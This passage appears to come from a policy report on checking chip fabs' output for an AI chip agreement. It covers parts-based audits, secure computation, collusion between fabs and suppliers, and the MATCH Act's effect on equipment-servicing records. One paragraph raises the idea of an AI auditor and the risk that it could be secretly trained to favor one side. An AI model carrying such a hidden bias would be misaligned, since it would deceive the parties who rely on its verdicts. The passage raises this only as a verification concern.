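The time limits are illustrative. Delays matter because a fab hiding 1,000 wafer starts a month could make another 79,000 chips the size of an H100 during the nine weeks of the first three stages. It would already have made about 450,000 in the year the check covered.

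A quarterly check would catch some cheating sooner, but it would be less accurate. If a fab adds a month's supply of rings to its storeroom, its deliveries rise by 8 percent over a year but by 33 percent over a quarter. A sensible compromise might be to keep the yearly check and add a quarterly one with a much wider threshold, which would catch only large violations.

When a case closes, the auditor deletes the figures and keeps the published strings. If someone reopens the case years later, the fab and the makers can produce their documents again, and the strings will show whether anyone has changed the documents.

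### A trusted auditor or a joint computation

In this design, the auditor sees everything that the fab and the makers submit. The auditor could be an accounting firm or a small office of the treaty body, with staff from countries that both sides accept. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar arrangement for AI training, where inspectors would rerun some of a company's computing work in a data center that all parties trust not to leak. They say this would be hard to do. An office that reads a few dozen numbers per fab would be much easier to secure than a data center.

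A human auditor can use judgment and, for example, ask why a fab files 37.5 etch passes for a process in which similar fabs need 30. But the auditor's office would hold output figures for all the fabs in the agreement, so a single leak could expose them all. Chen obtained some of the most closely guarded secrets in the industry with the help of a few insiders, and an auditor's staff could photograph a screen too. Access to those figures would also give governments a strong incentive to recruit someone on the staff.

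With secure computation, nobody gets all the figures. Several parties calculate a joint answer from their private numbers without seeing each other's. The simplest form only adds. Suppose three competing suppliers sold a fab 900, 350 and 250 rings. Each supplier splits its figure into three random-looking pieces whose sum, keeping only the last four digits, equals the figure, and sends each piece to a different computer.

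| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum, last four digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A (900 rings) | 4,112 | 7,305 | 9,483 | 0900 |
| Supplier B (350 rings) | 2,640 | 5,021 | 2,689 | 0350 |
| Supplier C (250 rings) | 8,816 | 1,190 | 244 | 0250 |
| Each computer's total | 5,568 | 3,516 | 2,416 | 1500 |

Computer 1 receives only 4,112, 2,640 and 8,816, which look random and reveal nothing about anyone's sales. When the three computers publish their totals, anybody can add them and get 1,500. The fab's government, the makers' governments and the treaty body could run one computer each, and all three would have to collude to recover a supplier's figure from the pieces.

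More elaborate methods can also multiply and compare hidden numbers. The fab would enter its wafer starts, stock change and etch passes, the makers would enter their deliveries, and the treaty body would enter its estimate of ring life. The computers would produce a single yes or no without revealing even the total of 1,500. The calculation is tiny by modern standards. In 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers used secure computation to trade contracts for growing sugar beet, so that the factory buying their crop wouldn't see their individual bids.

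A closer parallel comes from Estonia, where companies objected to giving the tax authority their invoices. The software company Cybernetica built a prototype that used secure computation to match buyers' and sellers' declarations, a task nearly the same as matching a fab's parts with its suppliers' sales. The tax authority tested it but ended up collecting the invoice data in the ordinary way. The companies had to accept their own government as the trusted party. China and the United States have no such authority above them, so secure computation might be worth the extra effort for them.

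A practical weakness of secure computation is that it provides no way to question the inputs. The parties could program it to reject unlikely ones, such as more than 35 etch passes for a certain process, but only if they had anticipated the problem. It also covers only the first comparison. If that reveals a gap, someone has to read invoices and count rings in a storeroom, so the parties would still need a trusted auditor. That auditor would see figures only for flagged fabs, perhaps one or two a year instead of twenty.

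A third possibility is an AI auditor. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trusted could check complex claims about AI models and reveal only the result. Such a system might also check service records, including engineers' free-text notes, which secure computation handles badly. It would read the files on an isolated computer, report its answer and then be erased. Both sides would first need to be sure that nobody had trained it to favor one of them, and existing methods can't reliably rule that out.

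The human auditor seems the better choice for a first agreement because an auditor needs no new technology and can learn from early mistakes. Secure computation would be worth adding if a state refused to show anyone its fabs' figures.

### False figures and collusion

Neither method can show whether a number was true when someone entered it. The published string proves only that a fab hasn't changed its declaration since sealing it, so the declaration could have been false from the start. A spare-parts count could likewise leave out a second storeroom. The calculation also covers only the suppliers that take part, so it misses rings from an unknown supplier.

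Some false inputs are easier to catch than others. Inspectors can count spare parts and roughly estimate etch passes from a finished chip. A maker that understated its deliveries would also have to falsify its sales accounts to match, and its financial auditors and tax authorities examine those too. The worst case is a false figure that matches everyone else's, because it would pass the check.

If a fab and an equipment maker colluded by agreeing on a false total beforehand, their figures would match and they would pass the comparison every year. Secure computation would make the collusion harder to notice, because nobody would see the matching figures. In the TSMC case, insiders at a fab helped an employee of its supplier. A supplier's insiders could similarly help a fab by telling it, before it sealed its declaration, what the counters and returned parts showed.

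Comparing several makers' records would make collusion harder, as would rewarding employees who report it. Auditors could also compare the number of rings a maker produced with the total it recorded as sold. But a factory hiding 1,000 wafer starts a month would need only 60 extra rings a year. A single salesperson could book those to another customer, and they would go unnoticed among the many thousands a large supplier sells.

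## What do export controls allow, and what would a servicing ban do to the records?

The United States has kept American equipment makers out of most advanced Chinese-owned fabs since October 2022, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still service machines in China. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could stop much of that work. A complete ban would probably lower Chinese chip output, though nobody knows by how much. It would also end most foreign service records from the fabs that matter most to an agreement on AI chips. The latest version of the bill would instead require American permission for servicing, so its effect on the records would depend on how often officials granted permission.

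### What the rules allow in December 2026

The American rule of October 2022 applies to "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and companies set up under American law. Without a license, they may not help a fab in China make advanced chips, including by servicing its machines. The rule covers logic chips of the 16- and 14-nanometer generations or newer, DRAM of 18 nanometers or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. Lam and KLA withdrew their engineers from Yangtze Memory because of the rule.

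In 2023 Washington exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in certain allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. An American engineer at ASML can therefore repair a scanner in a fab where Lam's engineers can't work. But the exemption doesn't cover American companies such as Cymer, ASML's laser business. Cymer's exclusion may already have weakened the laser pulse count, the most promising record for fabs without EUV machines. ASML doesn't disclose whether it still bills any advanced Chinese fab by the pulse.

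American companies also need a license to send parts to any firm on the Entity List, even for a fab that makes simple chips. Another American rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids companies from servicing an item they know was exported illegally. This rule presumably covers the implanters that Applied Materials shipped to SMIC without licenses. Unless BIS, the export control agency, has made an exception, Applied should have stopped adding to its service records on those machines.

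The Netherlands has required a license to export newer immersion scanners since September 2023, and two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, since September 2024. ASML also needs a license for the spare parts, software and technology that go with controlled scanners. Most serious repairs need at least one of these, so the Dutch government can prevent those repairs by refusing a license, even without a general ban on servicing.

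Japan has required licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, and it also controls related technology. It has no equivalent of the US persons rule, so Tokyo Electron's engineers can keep working in China if anything they bring is uncontrolled or licensed.

No equipment maker publishes a list of the Chinese fabs it services, but the rules imply roughly the following.

| Fab in China | Applied Materials, Lam, KLA | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
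|---|---|---|
| Older processes, owner not on the Entity List | May service it | May service it, with home-country licenses for controlled items |
| Older processes, owner on the Entity List | Need a US license | As above, plus a US license for American parts |
| Advanced, Chinese-owned | Barred without a US license | Not barred outright, but depend on the same licenses |
| Advanced, foreign-owned, such as SK Hynix's in Wuxi | May service it under US approvals | May service it, with licenses for controlled items |

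At an advanced SMIC fab, ASML and Tokyo Electron are therefore probably the only foreign equipment makers with large service records that are still growing. At a fab making simple chips for cars, all five companies may be adding to their records every week. An inspector would get the most complete records from the fabs least likely to make AI chips.

### What the MATCH Act's texts would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), introduced on April 2, would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls. If they didn't, the United States would require licenses for servicing at certain fabs and deny those licenses as a matter of policy.

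The MATCH Act could apply to ASML because it covers any foreign-made item that contains American content or chips made using American technology, as practically every modern fab machine does. In December 2024 the US government extended its controls to many foreign-made machines but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own rules. The bill would override that exemption for any ally that didn't tighten its rules.

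The bill covers advanced fabs in China and any facility that SMIC, Huawei, Yangtze Memory, the memory maker CXMT or the chipmaker Hua Hong has ever owned. It would also restrict the servicing of immersion scanners anywhere in the country, with an exemption for existing fabs that foreign companies own and run. Covering older fabs would make it harder for a company to buy parts through one site and use them at another. But it would also end the service records from those fabs, and an inspector would need those records to add up a company's activity across all its sites.

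The definition of "servicing" covers remote work as well as visits, and lists repair, calibration, testing, diagnosis, software updates and training. A specialist in the Netherlands who looked at a fault through a remote session would need a license. The list doesn't include receiving a wafer count automatically without giving any help. ASML could perhaps keep a connection open for that purpose, but the fab would have little reason to leave it on if it got nothing from it.

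The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on April 13, has the same deadline and the same policy of refusing servicing licenses. It adds that a diplomatic agreement with allies, helped by incentives, would be the best and most lasting solution.

A week later the bill's House sponsor rewrote it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies 240 days and separates exports from servicing. Officials would refuse an export license unless the applicant had a strong case. Servicing would also require a license, but the text doesn't require officials to refuse it. The rewrite also drops Huawei and Hua Hong from the list of named owners, though any advanced fab they run in China would still be covered. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that it removed a blanket ban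 on selling cryogenic etch tools to countries of concern but kept the restrictions on SMIC, CXMT and Yangtze Memory.

One clause in the rewritten bill could undo much of the softening. Officials would have to certify every year that servicing needs an American or allied license, and that applications "are reviewed under the same standard". The preceding item describes the presumption of denial for exports. If the clause refers to that standard, most servicing applications would be denied. It could also mean only that American and allied officials must apply the same test as each other. The clause remains in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which proposed in June to add the bill to the House's annual defense bill.

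| Version | Time for allies to act | Possible extension | Servicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, April 2 | 150 days | 90 days | License, refused as a policy |
| Senate bill, April 13 | 150 days | 90 days | License, refused as a policy |
| Rewritten House bill, April 20 | 240 days | 60 days | License, with no stated policy of refusal |
| House defense bill amendment, June 16 | 240 days | 60 days | License, with no stated policy of refusal |
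| Joint defense package, early December | 150 days | Not reported | US permission required |

### Where the bill stands

The rewritten bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and in July a version of it was added to the Senate's defense bill. Senator Banks's office (2026) reproduces a news report that it was one of three chip bills in the manager's amendment, a package of changes proposed by a bill's managers. Chow (2026) reported that Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains.

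On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip bills to the final defense package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as the first sign of his support. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree, and negotiators had by then softened the servicing rule from an outright ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China.

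Five days later the outcome looked less certain. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington on December 9 and 10 to argue against it. Congress aims to pass the defense bill before the end of December. If that bill doesn't include the MATCH Act, supporters will have to reintroduce the act, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

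So as of December 8, no American law bans ASML from servicing its machines in China.

### Would a ban reduce output?

Supporters of a ban argue that fab machines degrade without their makers' help, so output falls. They also think the present rules are unfair to American companies. Senator Ricketts, who introduced the Senate bill, says that China uses front companies to get around a patchwork of restrictions, and that American rules are stricter than those of close allies (Senator Ricketts's office, 2026). Tokyo Electron, for example, can sell and service etch machines in fabs that Lam has had to leave.

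The first argument is partly right. Scanners need new laser modules, replacement optics and regular calibration, and few people outside ASML know how to do the harder repairs. But a fab with spare capacity could lose machines without losing output. Suppose it has twenty scanners and uses 60 percent of their capacity. It could strip eight for parts and make as many wafers as before by running the other twelve at full capacity. A fab already running all twenty at full capacity would lose output as soon as it lost one.

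The fabs would also have time to stockpile parts before the ban began. In 240 days, the fab in the ring example would normally receive about 790 etch rings. If it doubled its orders during that time, it would begin the ban with an extra eight months' supply. Every published version of the bill would require officials who extended the deadline to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

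It's unclear from past restrictions how large the effect would be. Yangtze Memory and SMIC's advanced fabs both kept making chips after losing American service, but suppliers from other countries could still help them. A strictly enforced MATCH Act would be the first measure to cut off nearly all foreign service at once, so it could do more damage than the earlier restrictions did.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues against a ban, saying that servicing is how the company knows the state of its machines and that others would step in if ASML left. ASML has a financial interest in avoiding a ban, with up to $9 billion in sales at risk according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

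Fouquet's first claim is believable despite his interest in making it, because most of what ASML knows about an old immersion scanner comes from servicing it. But no inspectorate receives that knowledge, and ASML hasn't offered to share it with one. A ban would therefore destroy a possible source of evidence that nobody currently relies on.

Fouquet's second claim, that others could do the whole job, is harder to judge. They could probably take over the routine work, but they would have more trouble with a scanner's optics or software. If he is right, a ban would cost ASML its Chinese service income and barely affect China's output. If he is wrong, the ban would work much as its supporters hope. ASML would lose money in both cases, so its opposition to the bill isn't evidence either way.

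A lithography engineer who writes under the name LithoWar makes a different objection, that a ban would give ASML's machine data to a Chinese rival. Any firm that took over the repairs would learn which parts fail first, how the machine drifts and how to correct it, which would help it design a competing scanner. The fabs already own much of the data and could share some of it today. But a ban would remove one reason for restraint, because a fab that still wants ASML's help has to be careful about passing ASML's secrets to a competitor.

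In LithoWar's scenario, service records would still exist and might be very detailed, but a company under the declaring government's control would keep them. For an inspector, they would therefore fail the test of custody, as the fab's own production software does.

### The cost to an inspector

A complete servicing ban that everyone enforced would limit chip output more than any other servicing policy, but it would also do the most damage to the record of that output. New service reports would stop on the day the ban took effect, while output would decline over months or years as machines broke down.

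Suppose a fab declares 20,000 wafer starts a month and has enough machines for 60,000. With good parts records and a verified year to compare them with, an inspector would notice hidden production above about 1,500 wafer starts a month. If a servicing ban cut the fab's capacity by a fifth, to 48,000, the fab could still start 28,000 more wafers a month than it declares, and the parts records would no longer reveal it. The inspector would have to rely on other evidence, such as electricity use, memory supply and packaging.

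A ban can still make sense if no agreement on AI chips is likely, because a government that wants to slow China down loses little by giving up records that nobody inspects. A ban looks much worse if that government hopes to negotiate production limits within a few years, because the fabs it most wants to check would by then have a long gap in their service records.

Part of the record would survive a ban, because a scanner's lifetime wafer counter keeps running whether or not anyone from ASML visits. If the counter showed 3 million wafers just before the ban and 6.6 million five years later, the scanner would have made 3.6 million passes in between, an average of 60,000 a month. The second reading would come far too late to stop any cheating, and a repair firm could have replaced or altered the counter. Still, asking ASML to take a final reading from every scanner before a ban began would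 take very little effort. The House texts would expire after five years, so someone might then be able to take the second reading.

The softer version of the bill would allow a more useful arrangement, because BIS can attach conditions to a license. It could let ASML replace a laser only if the engineer recorded the wafer and pulse counts. The fab would get its scanner repaired, and the record would be better than it is now. A fab that refused would have to do without ASML's service. The problem is that ASML's engineers would be collecting production data on American orders, which is very close to the "eyes and ears" role the company denies having offered to play. China would be more likely to accept the same exchange if an international agreement set the terms and the fab got a copy of the record after filing its declaration.

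A fixed policy of refusal would rule out this exchange of servicing for production data. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that chip controls written into law would be much harder to change than today's rules, which an administration can revise by itself. A president who wanted to offer China the exchange would first have to persuade Congress to amend the law. Under a license requirement without a policy of refusal, the president's officials could approve the licenses.

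### Is service data a controlled export?

Export controls apply to technical information as well as to machines, so an equipment maker would have to find out whether it needed a license to give service data to an international inspectorate. It probably would not need one for the entries that matter most for checking a factory's output.

American rules define technology as information needed for activities such as developing, producing, operating, installing, maintaining or repairing an item. Serial numbers, wafer counts and the number of etch rings a fab received last year don't help anyone do any of these things, but a repair manual clearly does. Sensor logs are harder to classify because they can reveal much of a recipe.

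Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. If Lam let a Chinese auditor read a controlled repair procedure, it would need the same permission as for sending the procedure to China. An inspectorate that both China and the United States trusted would almost certainly employ Chinese staff, which is another reason to give it totals instead of the logs.

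European rules depend more on where the data go. Sending controlled technology out of the European Union is an export, but giving it to an office inside the Union generally isn't. If a chip inspectorate were in Vienna, like the IAEA, or in The Hague, like the OPCW, ASML could probably give it even fairly technical files without an EU export license, as long as the files stayed there. American technology in those files would remain under American rules.

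American export rules already contain an exception, License Exception GOV, for certain exports to the International Atomic Energy Agency and to chemical weapons inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could add a chip inspectorate to it, preferably with a list of the service-record entries that equipment makers may share.

Export controls might also stop a maker from sending an engineer to help the inspectors. If a Lam engineer went to an advanced Chinese fab only to read wafer counters, BIS might not consider that help with making chips. But the MATCH Act's definition of servicing includes testing and diagnosing, and a cautious lawyer could decide that reading a counter is one or the other. Lam would want written permission before sending anyone.

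### License files as a second record

When a part needs an export license, a government has a file on it. A US application lists the item, quantity, value, buyer and intended use. An inspector could check the equipment maker's reports against these files, because they are separate from the maker's records and lying in them is a crime.

The most interesting files concern the Chinese fabs of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory makers. Until the end of 2025, both companies had a standing authorization to bring in American equipment and parts without a license for each shipment. Washington then replaced this with annual approvals for 2026. When American officials proposed this system in September 2025, Bloomberg reported that the companies would have to request exact quantities of restricted equipment, parts and materials for the year ahead.

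A request like that could be more complete than any single maker's records, because it would cover parts from many suppliers. BIS has also said it intends to let these fabs keep running but not expand or upgrade. To apply that policy, an official has to judge whether a requested quantity of parts fits the fab's present output or a larger one. An inspector would make nearly the same calculation to estimate wafer starts, but BIS hasn't published its method.

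The quantities in a license are upper limits, and companies have good reason to request more than they expect to need. Suppose a fab gets approval for 2,000 rings, receives 1,500 and uses 1,200. In the earlier example, 1,200 rings meant 20,000 wafer starts a month. An inspector who worked from the approval would estimate 33,000. An inspector who used export declarations, which exporters file with the US government when goods leave the country, would estimate 25,000, but the declarations would not cover parts shipped from a warehouse in Singapore or made in South Korea.

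These fabs are also not the main concern for an agreement on AI chips, because Samsung's fab in Xi'an makes flash memory, and SK Hynix makes ordinary DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. A refused export license application for an advanced SMIC fab would show only that someone had wanted to send a part there.

The MATCH Act's license requirement would make ASML apply to BIS before servicing restricted scanners at Chinese fabs, and ASML would presumably have to identify the machines and describe the work. The applications would give BIS records of ASML's service business in China that it doesn't have today. But the more licenses BIS refused, the less it would learn from them about what the machines were doing.

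The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to withhold license applications and decisions from the public, even under the Freedom of Information Act, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Certain congressional committees can ask to see them. Because the ban is on public disclosure, the secretary could probably share figures with an inspectorate that kept them confidential, but an agreement should require this rather than leave it to each secretary. The Dutch files are no easier to see. Reuters reported in January 2025 that the Dutch government had left most of ASML's sales to China out of its published figures on sensitive exports.

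China would have a strong objection to any use of these license files. Lam doesn't need an export license to send etch rings to a fab in Arizona, so the US government has no license files on American fabs. An agreement that treated the files as evidence would expose far more about Chinese production than American, and the government most likely to accuse China of cheating would hold them.
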